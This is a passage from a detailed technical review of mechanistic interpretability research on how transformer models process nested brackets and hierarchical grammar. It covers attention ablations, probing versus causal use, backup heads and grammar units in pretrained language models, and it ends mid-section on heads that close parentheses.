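The models' attention patterns varied with the random seed, the learning rate and how the model represented position. The paper reports that most were not stack-like but gives no count, so we don't know what proportion of the runs produced stack-like patterns. Some of the examples also came from models with a minimal first layer, which can't attend cleanly to the stack top on many strings.

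The paper measures how much attention patterns differed between runs. It averages the squared difference between two tables of attention weights over pairs from 40 random initialisations. On the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`, the result was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, while tables of random weights differed by 2.85. With a minimal first layer, the difference was only 0.24.

Values close to the random baseline don't mean that the heads attended at random, because random tables spread their attention thinly and so resemble each other more than two sharply focused heads that attend to different tokens do. In further tests with other strings, the trained models differed from each other by more than random tables did. The measure shows convincingly that retraining gives different attention patterns, but a mixture of stack-like and other patterns would also produce a high value.

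Balance was more clearly connected to performance. The researchers tested models with a minimal first layer on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length. Models did worse the more they violated the balance condition. The researchers then added a training penalty that compared the model's output on a string with its output on the same string preceded by a block of closed brackets. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

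In models trained on prefixes, which can end with brackets still open, balance violations no longer predicted accuracy on long strings. The penalty still helped, so it may work partly by teaching the model directly to ignore closed brackets, regardless of its effect on the measured balance.

A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the model's task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern doesn't help with copying, which the model can do by passing each token along the residual stream.

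Stack-like attention arises reliably in some settings. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The first layer attended broadly and computed depth, and the second used the depth to find the most recent open bracket, much as in the construction by Yao and colleagues.

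To test how well this description explained the models, the researchers replaced the second layer's attention with a version that attended only to the highest-scoring token. The predictions stayed nearly the same, even on bracket patterns new to the models, except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original models were about 75 per cent accurate, and the simplified ones were slightly more accurate. Simplifying the attention had removed some errors, so anyone relying on the description would overestimate how well the original models cope with greater depth.

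### Cutting the link to the stack top

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) asked whether the model depends on this attention. They also used two-layer, one-head models with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, along with four harder versions that had up to 40 types and depths of up to 18. They scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets, following *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

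In the second layer of the widest standard models, the stack top received an attention weight of about 0.98 to 0.997, compared with 0.013 under uniform attention. This pattern was in place by step 5,000 of 500,000, so it didn't need very long training to appear. Late emergence was plausible because Murty and colleagues had found that accuracy on new bracket patterns keeps improving long after accuracy on familiar ones has levelled off.

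The researchers then cut the link to the stack top before the softmax. On the harder versions, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967 on average. Cutting a random link lowered it by only 0.014. Subtracting the drop from the original accuracy shows how little was left:

| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, link cut | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
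| 30 | 14 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

The models ended up almost exactly at chance, as we would expect if they had lost all information about which bracket was open.

Cutting a random link is a weak control, though. The stack top receives 0.98 of the attention, so cutting almost any other link removes very little. Cutting the main link also makes the softmax multiply the remaining weights by 50 or more, so the amplified signal from another bracket might explain part of the failure. Cutting the link after the softmax would test this.

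Activation patching independently supports this. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activations at the closing position, one stage at a time. Restoring them just before the second layer's attention had essentially no effect, but restoring them just after it fully corrected the prediction.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the complete repair was inevitable, because everything after that stage depends only on the restored vector. The lack of any repair before that stage is more informative, because it shows that the type of the open bracket had not yet reached the closing position. The second layer's attention must therefore have brought it there.

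### Depth: decodable, but is it used?

Information can be decodable from a model even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether this happens with nesting. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined whether it happens in image models trained to count.

They trained linear classifiers to recover the depth at each token and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. For depth, the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. The researchers then removed the directions that the classifiers relied on. Removing depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder models. Removing distance directions did much less damage than removing random ones:

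| Directions removed, out of 64 | Fall in accuracy, distance directions | Fall in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The paper concludes that depth and distance are decodable but not necessary for the prediction. Its appendix supports a narrower conclusion. Removing 8 directions of the same kind from the second layer's queries and keys reduced attention to the stack top by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. Depth and distance therefore seem to help set the attention the model depends on.

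The two results are compatible because of where the information is removed. The classifiers use the output of the last block, which the model computes after its attention has found the stack top. The first set of removals appears to have been made there too, which would be too late to affect the attention. By then the prediction depends only on the type of the open bracket, and random directions are more likely than the distance directions to overlap with that information.

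The query-and-key test needs a random control as well, and the paper doesn't report one. Removing eight random directions from the residual stream roughly halved accuracy, so removing eight from the queries and keys might also reduce accuracy a lot, regardless of what those directions represent.

A small effect can also mean that the removal didn't work. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new classifier after removing the direction the old one used. In a transformer trained to output bracket depth, the new classifier was as accurate as the old one, at 1.000. Depth was still encoded in other directions, so removing one direction couldn't show whether the model needed the depth information.

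Jiang then removed directions one at a time, fitting a new classifier after each removal. Removing 32 of 128 directions this way reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for 32 random directions. The models' reliance on depth is unsurprising, since they had to output it. The check can be used more widely, but Sharma and colleagues don't report doing it.

One of their results suggests it would have been worthwhile. A classifier could recover the type of the stack top perfectly from the last block, yet removing the direction the classifier used had a much smaller effect than cutting the attention link. The model computes its answer from that block's output, and the right answer depends on the type of the stack top, so the information must have survived the removal in a form the model could still use.

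*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) showed that depth was decodable from models trained on languages that need only counting, where the answer depends directly on depth. In these languages, several bracket types can interleave freely, so `([)]` is legal, and a closing bracket is allowed whenever its own type has a positive count.

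Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, removed one depth direction from such a model just before its output. The share of strings that the model got entirely right fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy per token also fell, but by less. Whole-string accuracy is a strict measure, because a single mistake fails the string. If a model were right on 90 per cent of tokens and its errors were independent, it would get only about 4 per cent of 30-token strings right.

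Singh's model uses the counts to determine which brackets are legal. Sharma and colleagues' models have to output a bracket type, and they seem to need depth only earlier, to find the right bracket. A claim that depth is unused therefore needs to be limited to a particular computation.

### The sentence task

Sharma and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer model on simple sentences, each with one subject and up to three prepositional phrases. The nouns in the phrases were randomly singular or plural. The model had to choose a verb form that agreed with the subject, as in "The keys near the cabinet are". It was 99.2 to 99.4 per cent accurate regardless of the number of phrases.

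With three of the four seeds, cutting the second layer's link from the verb position to the subject lowered accuracy by about 0.50, to chance level for a choice between singular and plural. With the fourth seed, the model also carried the subject's number through the first layer, so cutting the link in the second layer was not enough to destroy performance, but cutting it in both layers was.

Similarly, one of the retrained bracket models reached comparable accuracy, but its specialised attention was in the first layer, so a search limited to the second layer would have missed it.

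The sentence task shows that a model can depend on a single link when it processes words, but it provides little evidence about nesting. English prepositional phrases normally follow the noun they modify, so a head could succeed by always attending to the first noun. The sentences also contain no embedded clauses, and the task had no matched sequential version.

### How the 2023 and 2026 results fit together

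The theorem is about which solutions are possible, whereas cutting a link tests the solution that one trained model has found. A bracket model can depend completely on stack-top attention even though another model could do without it. Wen and colleagues state that their results don't rule out interpretable attention patterns.

Both kinds of solution also satisfy the requirement that closed pairs must not affect the answer. The contributions of the two brackets in a pair cancel under uniform attention, while stack-top attention gives both brackets almost no weight. These small weights could add up over a very long string, but this needn't matter at the lengths the model processes.

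The experiments also used quite different models:

| Study | Bracket types | Maximum depth | Width of the residual stream | Heads per layer | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 1 to 4 | No fixed cap | 256 | 4 | Stack-like with a start symbol |
| Wen and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 50 in the main tests | 1 | Mostly not stack-like |
| Friedman and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 32 | 1 | Stack-like |
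| Sharma and colleagues | 20 to 40 | 10 to 18 | 16 to 64 | 1 | Stack-like, with one seed using the first layer |

These differences suggest one reason the patterns differed. The uniform solution described above needs a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. With 2 types and 4 depths, that is 8 directions, which fit easily into a width of 50, but 20 types and 10 depths require 200, far more than a width of 64 can hold without overlap. A head that retrieves only the stack top has to carry just one bracket type at a time.

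This explanation is untested, and models can often store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap slightly. It also doesn't explain why a start symbol mattered so much in 2020. The explanation could be tested with little compute by training the same architecture with different widths and numbers of bracket types, and counting how many seeds develop stack-top attention in each case. The counts would also show how often this attention pattern develops, which the 2023 paper doesn't report.

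### What one head per layer leaves untested

In a model with one head per layer, cutting the head's link is the same as cutting the layer's link. The experiment can show that the second layer's attention to the stack top matters, but it can't show that one head has specialised while others in the layer do something different. The layer has no other heads to use as controls or to take over when the link is cut.

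A layer with several heads might divide the work differently. One head could attend to the stack top while another collected the whole stack by uniform attention. Cutting the first head's link to the stack top might then do little damage, even though that head would be doing the same job as before. The four-head models from 2020 could have been used to test this, but the researchers only looked at their attention.

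Jiang's transformers had four heads per layer, and in the first layer all four attended to open brackets almost equally, with average scores between 0.221 and 0.222, so none stood out as a bracket specialist. But those models only had to output the depth, which averaging over the string can provide, so they didn't need a head that finds the top of the stack. Jiang also didn't remove the heads one by one, so we don't know how many the model could lose without performing worse.

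Whether the head is specific to nesting is also untested. The link-cutting study measured accuracy on distant bracket pairs, and in a string made only of brackets, such pairs always have other brackets nested inside them. In a flat string such as `()[]`, the model still has to track which bracket is open, and cutting the link might reduce accuracy just as much. If so, the head's selectivity would be near zero, and it would be better described as retrieving the open bracket than as specialising in nesting.

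A follow-up could train four-head versions of the same models with several seeds, then block attention to the stack top in each head separately and in all four together. The tests would use nested and sequential strings, with filler tokens added to match the distances. If blocking it in one head caused most of the drop in performance in most seeds, and the drop was larger on nested strings than on sequential ones, that would be good evidence for a specialised head. If performance dropped seriously only when it was blocked in all four heads, the layer would still depend on stack-top attention, but no single head would account for that dependence.

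## Heads that predict nested behaviour without producing it

In the link-cutting experiments, the model needed the attention pattern that the researchers saw. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that certain attention patterns predict that a model will handle nesting correctly, yet some models with these patterns handle it better once the patterns are removed. The threshold test for misplaced closing brackets also comes from this study, which was first posted in July 2025 and has since been revised. Its 270 models have two or four heads per layer, not one.

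### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each model reads a string of round brackets and labels it valid or invalid. It could use a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when counted from left to right. Li and colleagues trained the models only on strings that satisfy both rules, such as `(())()`, or neither, such as `(()((`, so either rule classifies every training string correctly.

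The test of which rule a model had learned used 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but break the nesting rule, such as `))((()`. A model that only checks whether the counts match accepts all of these strings, while a model that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). Li and colleagues trained each of these 18 combinations 15 times, using five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but they treated the new strings very differently:

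| Layers | Models | Accepted every new string | Rejected at least 90% of new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Only three models rejected every new string, so "follows the nesting rule" is an approximation for nearly all the models it describes.

Some one-layer models trained without weight decay instead accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones.

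### Violation-detecting and sign-matching heads

Li and colleagues then examined where each head attends from the end-of-sequence token, where the model gives its answer. Two types of head separate violations (positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones) from the other positions:

- A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to the violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to the violations only if the string ends on one. Otherwise, it gives more attention to the other positions.

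| String | Opening minus closing, at each position | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1 | Position 3 | Position 3 |
| `())((` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | Position 3 | Positions 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| `))((()` (new) | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Positions 1 to 3 | Positions 4 to 6 |

A head belongs to a type if it follows that type's pattern on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Neither type appeared in the first layer of any model, so the one-layer models had none.

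Of the models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type, and 8 per cent both. The remaining 2 per cent had heads that tracked nesting but fitted neither description.

On the new strings, 77 per cent of these heads still separated violations from other positions, but a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring the violations. A description of a head that is correct on familiar strings can therefore be wrong on new ones.

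### How well the heads predict the rule

Among models with two or three layers, those with a head that tracked nesting on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new ones. The revised paper measures this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Models with familiar settings | Models with a new setting |
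|---|---|---|
| Has a nesting-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the researchers fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. One-layer models never follow the nesting rule and never have these heads, which makes the task easier for all three predictors. In the second column, they held out all the models with one combination of depth and weight decay at a time, and scored only combinations that contained both kinds of model. Attention patterns improved the predictions in this second test, which is the better test of whether they add anything.

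The five attention statistics, which include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, don't refer to nesting. They predict the rule about as well as the nesting-tracking heads do, so the result doesn't show that attention is informative because it tracks nesting, and the heads' main advantage is that they are easier to interpret.

### Removing the attention patterns

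Li and colleagues next forced every head in a model to attend uniformly. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the new strings, as we would expect if those heads help apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting them, although both types of head are about equally associated with the rule.

Replacing each head's attention pattern with its average pattern over the new strings gave the same result. Changing one head at a time did too, though the effects were smaller. The single-head plot shows the head with the largest effect in each model, which exaggerates the size of the effects but wouldn't by itself make the two types differ in direction.

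The table above suggests an untested explanation for why removing sign-matching attention could help. Every new string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head gives more weight to positions that are not violations and less to the violations, which are the only evidence that the string is invalid. Uniform attention restores some of that lost weight.

Removing the two types of head has opposite effects when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the *new* strings, but removing either type tends to make models worse at nesting when the classification uses familiar strings. Someone who had found a sign-matching head using only familiar strings would therefore have been wrong, on average, to expect an improvement from removing it. The study does show that an attention pattern can accompany nested behaviour while working against it, but the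 heads that predict this behaviour in advance and the heads that suppress it come from two different classifications.

On familiar strings, uniform attention lowered accuracy by only 0.5 per cent on average. The effects on familiar and new strings correlated at just 0.24, so an ablation's effect on familiar strings only weakly predicts its effect on new ones.

### Turning statements into questions

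The second set of models turns statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the incorrect rule moves the first auxiliary. Both rules fit the training examples, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the incorrect rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed how the training data influence which rule a model learns. They also trained their models to copy statements, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb. Without statements of that kind, none of 50 training runs learned the correct rule. When the copying examples mixed sentence types, some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and others kept switching during training.

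Li and colleagues used this procedure to train 79 models with six layers and eight heads per layer, which differ essentially only in their seeds. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers reliably attended to the main auxiliary. These models were more likely to apply the correct rule to new sentences (p = 0.007), and having such a head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.76.

Removing the heads' attention patterns changed almost nothing:

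| Replacement | Average change in the probability of the correct auxiliary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention pattern | +0.002 | −0.004 to +0.009 |
| Uniform attention | −0.007 | −0.020 to +0.004 |

Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect in all 59 models. The intervals are too narrow for large gains in some models to have cancelled out large losses in many others.

These heads therefore predict the rule, but the interventions showed no sign that they support or suppress it. Li and colleagues accept that the improvement they saw with brackets is "not a general result but a proof of existence".

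### Are prediction and causal role separate goals?

Li and colleagues argue that an attention pattern can be a trace of a rule the model has learned, and that such traces are useful even if the model never uses them. An unused trace can still predict the model's behaviour, although changing it would not change that behaviour. Li and colleagues compare their method with twin studies in genetics, which reveal a lot without editing any genes.

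Predicting behaviour on new inputs is also useful in itself. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to warn of failures before a model is released, which requires claims that are predictive as well as falsifiable and reproducible. A developer who only needs to know whether a model will fail on badly nested input can use a head that predicts the failure, even if the head doesn't cause it.

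It is hard to know when a head that predicts nested behaviour without producing it will stop predicting it. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one set of data carries over to another only if the evidence rules out explanations that fit the first set and fail on the second. In the bracket study, the number of layers, the number of heads and weight decay were the best predictors for familiar settings, at 0.95, but were almost useless for a new setting, at 0.54. Attention patterns remained more predictive, but nobody knows why they predict the rule, so it's hard to say where they would fail.

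There is also evidence that causal information improves prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer individual prompts correctly. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found an internal variable for whether the right name comes first or second. The researchers copied this variable from a test prompt into prompts that the model had answered correctly, and predicted a correct answer on the test prompt if the output changed as it should.

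This method gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests with altered prompts, and its average AUROC was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. When the names in the example task came from another language, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence.

Part of the advantage may come from running the model many times for each prompt. A fairer comparison applies the same simple classifier to the causal variables and to the rest of the model's activity. The causal variables did better in seven of the ten tests, about equally well in two, and clearly worse in one.

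Huang and colleagues also found early-layer variables that had strong causal effects but poorly predicted whether the model's final answer was correct, probably because the model computes them either way.

Li and colleagues are right that the two goals are separate, in the sense that success at one doesn't establish success at the other. But one study predicts which rule a model will follow, while the other predicts whether a known model will answer a particular prompt correctly. Neither study justifies claiming that a head specialises in nesting without causal tests. A tendency for models with a certain head to follow the nesting rule is still a correlation, measured across models instead of across prompts.

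### Why a predictive head might not help

Li and colleagues suggest three explanations but did not test them. The first is that sign-matching heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule. These heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts, so they don't seem to be leftovers from an early stage of training. But removing a harmless by-product should make no difference, so this explanation fits the question-formation heads better than the sign-matching heads.

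The heads may instead malfunction on new data, and many do change their behaviour there. But a head could also keep following the same pattern and cause errors because that pattern no longer suits the strings, as in the explanation above.

The third explanation is about the small effect on familiar strings. Backup circuits might make up for the lost attention there but become unreliable on new strings. There is a simpler possibility, though. Counting is enough to classify the familiar strings, and uniform attention is enough for counting. A model could lose its ability to track nesting and still get nearly all of them right. (Uniform attention can even be enough for nesting, as the 2023 theory showed, so a model might not lose that ability at all.)

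Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found evidence that one model can contain two rules at once. They took a question-formation model partway through training, when it applied the correct rule to only 30 per cent of new sentences, and searched for heads to remove without changing the remaining weights. Removing one set of heads raised that figure to 100 per cent, while removing a different set lowered it to zero but left accuracy on familiar sentences at 100 per cent.

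The search used 100 of the new sentences, so it had some information about the right answers. But it failed on networks with random weights, which suggests the search didn't create the rules itself. When Ahuja and colleagues added training sentences that only the correct rule could explain, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the rival rule.

Removing a head can thus improve nested behaviour by weakening a competing rule. This may have happened with some of the sign-matching heads, although Ahuja and colleagues didn't study brackets or classify heads by their attention.

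### What a null ablation result means

If removing a head that tracks nesting has no measured effect, the choice of test strings could be the reason, as the bracket study shows. When a simpler rule such as counting also gives the right answers on those strings, the model can lose its nesting ability without losing accuracy. The test should therefore use strings on which the counting and nesting rules give different answers, and measure the logit difference as well as accuracy.

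Redundancy is another possible reason. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither rock matters.

Two heads might act at the same time, each sufficient to produce the behaviour alone, or one head might act only when the other is missing. Backup heads are an example of the second case. Mueller acknowledges that researchers had not yet found the first case in large language models, where the effects of several components usually add up, so each one is detectable.

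Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured in *Conditional Co-Ablation* how much backup heads can mask the effect of removing other heads. In GPT-2 small, the right name's lead over the wrong one started at 2.57. Removing the three main name-copying heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

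They also proved that a fully inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in any measurement of single heads in the intact model. These invented leads for the right answer show the problem:

| Heads removed | If the candidate is a backup | If the candidate is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Candidate only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Main head only | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2.2 |

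The two cases differ only in the last row. A researcher can distinguish them by measuring how much the effect of removing one head grows once another head is gone. Removing the backup has no effect while the main head is present and an effect of 1.7 once it is absent, an increase of 1.7. The same calculation for the main head gives 2.0 minus 0.3, which is also 1.7, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which head is the backup.

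Gong and colleagues use a similar score based on the whole output distribution. It identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC dropped to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

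*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a model that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in the model's first layer had equally concentrated attention, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none. Concentrated attention therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect. But removing one head at a time can't show whether the head with little effect is irrelevant or a backup.

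The researcher can remove a suspected nesting head and then score the other heads again to see whether any has become more important. If none has, and removing the head still changes nothing on strings where the two rules disagree, the researcher can reasonably conclude that the model doesn't need this head for nesting on those strings.

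## Pretrained models: grammar and closing parentheses

Pretrained language models learn nesting from ordinary text and code, along with everything else, so a head that handles nesting may well have other functions too. Three studies from 2025 searched these models for parts that handle grammar or brackets. One scored attention heads on how well they close parentheses. The other two scored single dimensions of the model's internal vectors, and each dimension combines contributions from many heads.

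### Nested and positional grammars

In January 2025, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared 18 small grammars, three nested and three positional in each of English, Italian and Japanese. These are the English ones, with dots for a beginning that stays the same:

| Type | Grammar | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Declarative | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Nested | Subordinate | Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter | … chapter the |
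| Nested | Passive | a chapter is read by a woman | … woman a |
| Positional | Negation | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Positional | Inversion | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |
| Positional | Wh-word | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? |

The six models tested had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had an instruction, ten labelled examples (five correct and five incorrect), and a new sentence for the model to judge with "Yes" or "No". The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was 96 to 98 per cent accurate on the English nested grammars and 61 to 81 per cent accurate on the positional ones. Across the six models, the difference in accuracy between nested and positional grammars was significant in English and Italian but not in Japanese (p = 0.2). Llama 3.1 70B scored 99 per cent on two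 of the three Japanese positional grammars, so positional rules aren't always hard for a model.

The researchers then used attribution patching to estimate how much each output dimension of every attention and feed-forward layer affected the answer. For each grammar, they kept the top 1 per cent of these units. Nested grammars shared more units with each other than with positional grammars, and positional grammars shared few even with each other. The researchers concluded that the models process the two types of grammar with largely separate components.

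The difference in overlap was significant (p < 0.001), but the appendix lists the same test statistics for English, Italian and Japanese. Either the tests pooled the languages or the table contains a copying error, so it's unclear how well the result holds in each language.

### A shortcut in the wrong answers

The wrong sentences in the nested grammars all come from swapping the last two words, so in English they all end in "a" or "the", which ordinary sentences almost never do. A model could solve all three English nested grammars by checking whether the sentence ends in an article. Units that detect a final article would matter for all three, producing a large overlap even if they had nothing to do with nesting. The Italian examples have the same flaw, and the wrong Japanese sentences all end in a particle that belongs earlier in the sentence.

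The positional grammars share no such cue. A wrong sentence ends in "doesn't" in one English grammar and in "when" in another. In the inversion grammar, the right sentence is the one that ends in an article. The small overlap between the two types, and among the positional grammars, could therefore come partly from how the researchers built the wrong sentences. A fairer test would put the error in the middle, as in "a woman a reads chapter", so that right and wrong sentences both end in a noun.

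The yes-or-no question also makes the task different for nested grammars and the others. The published example prompts ask "Is this sentence grammatical?", and the paper describes the prompt format as the same throughout. If so, the model has to answer "Yes" to "a woman reads a doesn't chapter", even though that is ungrammatical in English. It never has to go against English grammar in this way for a nested grammar.

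Only one of the nested grammars in each language has an embedded clause. In the English one, the error is inside the final noun phrase, so the model can find it without tracking the clause.

The low probability of an odd ending could also explain part of the result. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that eight models assigned to different endings of the same sentence. "A glass of cold water" was the normal ending, and "a glass of water cold" had the same kind of swap as the nested grammars. All eight models assigned lower probabilities to nonsensical but grammatical endings, such as "cold laptops", than to the swap. Merely unusual endings, such as "cold tears", were about as probable as the swap in seven models and less probable in the eighth. These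 output probabilities don't identify any units, but they suggest that a search for grammar units needs a control with strange, grammatical sentences.

### Removing the nested and positional units

To test the units causally, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the activations of the nested units, the positional units or a random set of equal size with averages, and measured the fall in accuracy. These are the p-values for the differences in damage between sets:

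| Accuracy measured on | Nested units vs positional units | Nested units vs random units | Positional units vs random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, nested | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |
| English, positional | 0.73 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Italian, nested | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Italian, positional | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Japanese, nested | 0.01 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Japanese, positional | 0.06 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

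On nested grammars, removing the nested units did significantly more damage than removing the positional units in all three languages. On positional grammars, the damage did not differ significantly between the two sets in any language. In English and Japanese, removing the nested units also did more damage on positional grammars than removing random units. The results therefore don't show two separate systems, each needed for only one type of grammar.

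A floor effect also makes the comparison harder. Llama 3.1 8B was 94 per cent accurate on English declarative sentences and 55 per cent accurate on English inversion. Its accuracy could fall 44 points on declaratives before reaching chance, which is 50 per cent, but only five points on inversion. Even if removing the nested units disrupted both tasks equally, the measured drop would be much larger on the nested one.

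Llama 2 7B and the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, were also exceptions, because removing either set hurt both types of grammar about equally. Results in Japanese only sometimes matched those in English and Italian. The researchers suggest that specialisation may increase with model size and the amount of training data. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the selective pattern while the larger Llama 2 7B did not.

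The versions with nonsense words test whether the units respond only to familiar language. Accuracy was lower on these versions. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy, for example, fell from 96 to 70 per cent on declarative sentences. But the units for English nested grammars overlapped strongly with those for the nonsense versions. Removing the English nested units also reduced accuracy on nonsense nested sentences more than removing the English positional units did (p = 0.004).

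This is good evidence that the units don't depend on familiar nouns and verbs. However, the nonsense sentences keep English articles and the same kind of error, as in "a wug ungos snorfle the", so a model could still use the shortcut of checking for an article at the end. On the nonsense positional grammars, the two sets again did about the same damage (p = 0.41).

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues caution that a single dimension often responds to many unrelated features. They add that the sets have no internal order, so they don't show how many mechanisms are involved or what each one does. They also acknowledge that they tested only grammaticality judgements and that the prompts may have made the models sensitive to valid grammar in general.

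The researchers measured attention outputs after the output projection, so no dimension belongs to a single head. The selected units also include feed-forward outputs, which don't come from heads. The researchers could therefore find that a layer matters for nested grammars even if none of its heads is specialised, or miss a specialised head whose contribution is spread over many dimensions.

### Later tests of the same idea

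No one seems to have repeated this experiment directly. The closest later work is a conference poster from October 2026, *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models* by Yang, Cao and colleagues. They searched Chinese versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 using frequency tagging. In this method, the text has phrases and sentences of regular length, and researchers look for units whose activity rises and falls at the same rate as the phrases or sentences. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) had already used this method to find such units in the feed-forward layers of six models.

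Yang and colleagues selected 1,337 units in Llama 2 and 1,681 in Llama 3, less than 0.4 per cent of each model. The activity of these units tracked syntactic depth even after the researchers controlled for length. Removing them lowered accuracy on a Chinese reading test towards chance, while removing random units from the same layers had no significant effect.

The layer-matched control makes this fairly strong evidence that the units matter, but reading comprehension depends on much more than nesting. Units that the model needs for any Chinese text could produce the same result. A comparison with flat sentences of equal length and difficulty would help show whether the units are specific to nesting.

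There is also evidence against a single set of grammar components. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the smallest circuits that could perform each of ten tasks in five models. They found that circuits for different grammatical tasks had little in common. The large overlap among Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' nested grammars may therefore be partly due to their shared question and type of error. But a circuit for one grammatical task worked better on other grammatical tasks than circuits for reasoning or factual recall did, so grammatical tasks do seem to share some useful components.

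### Heads that close parentheses

In a July 2025 study of seven models, Rai and colleagues measured individual heads. Their prompts were short lines of code such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. All seven tokenizers have single tokens for `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so each model has to output the right number of parentheses in one step. For each of the four cases, the researchers scored the heads on 350 prompts that differed only in a three-digit number.

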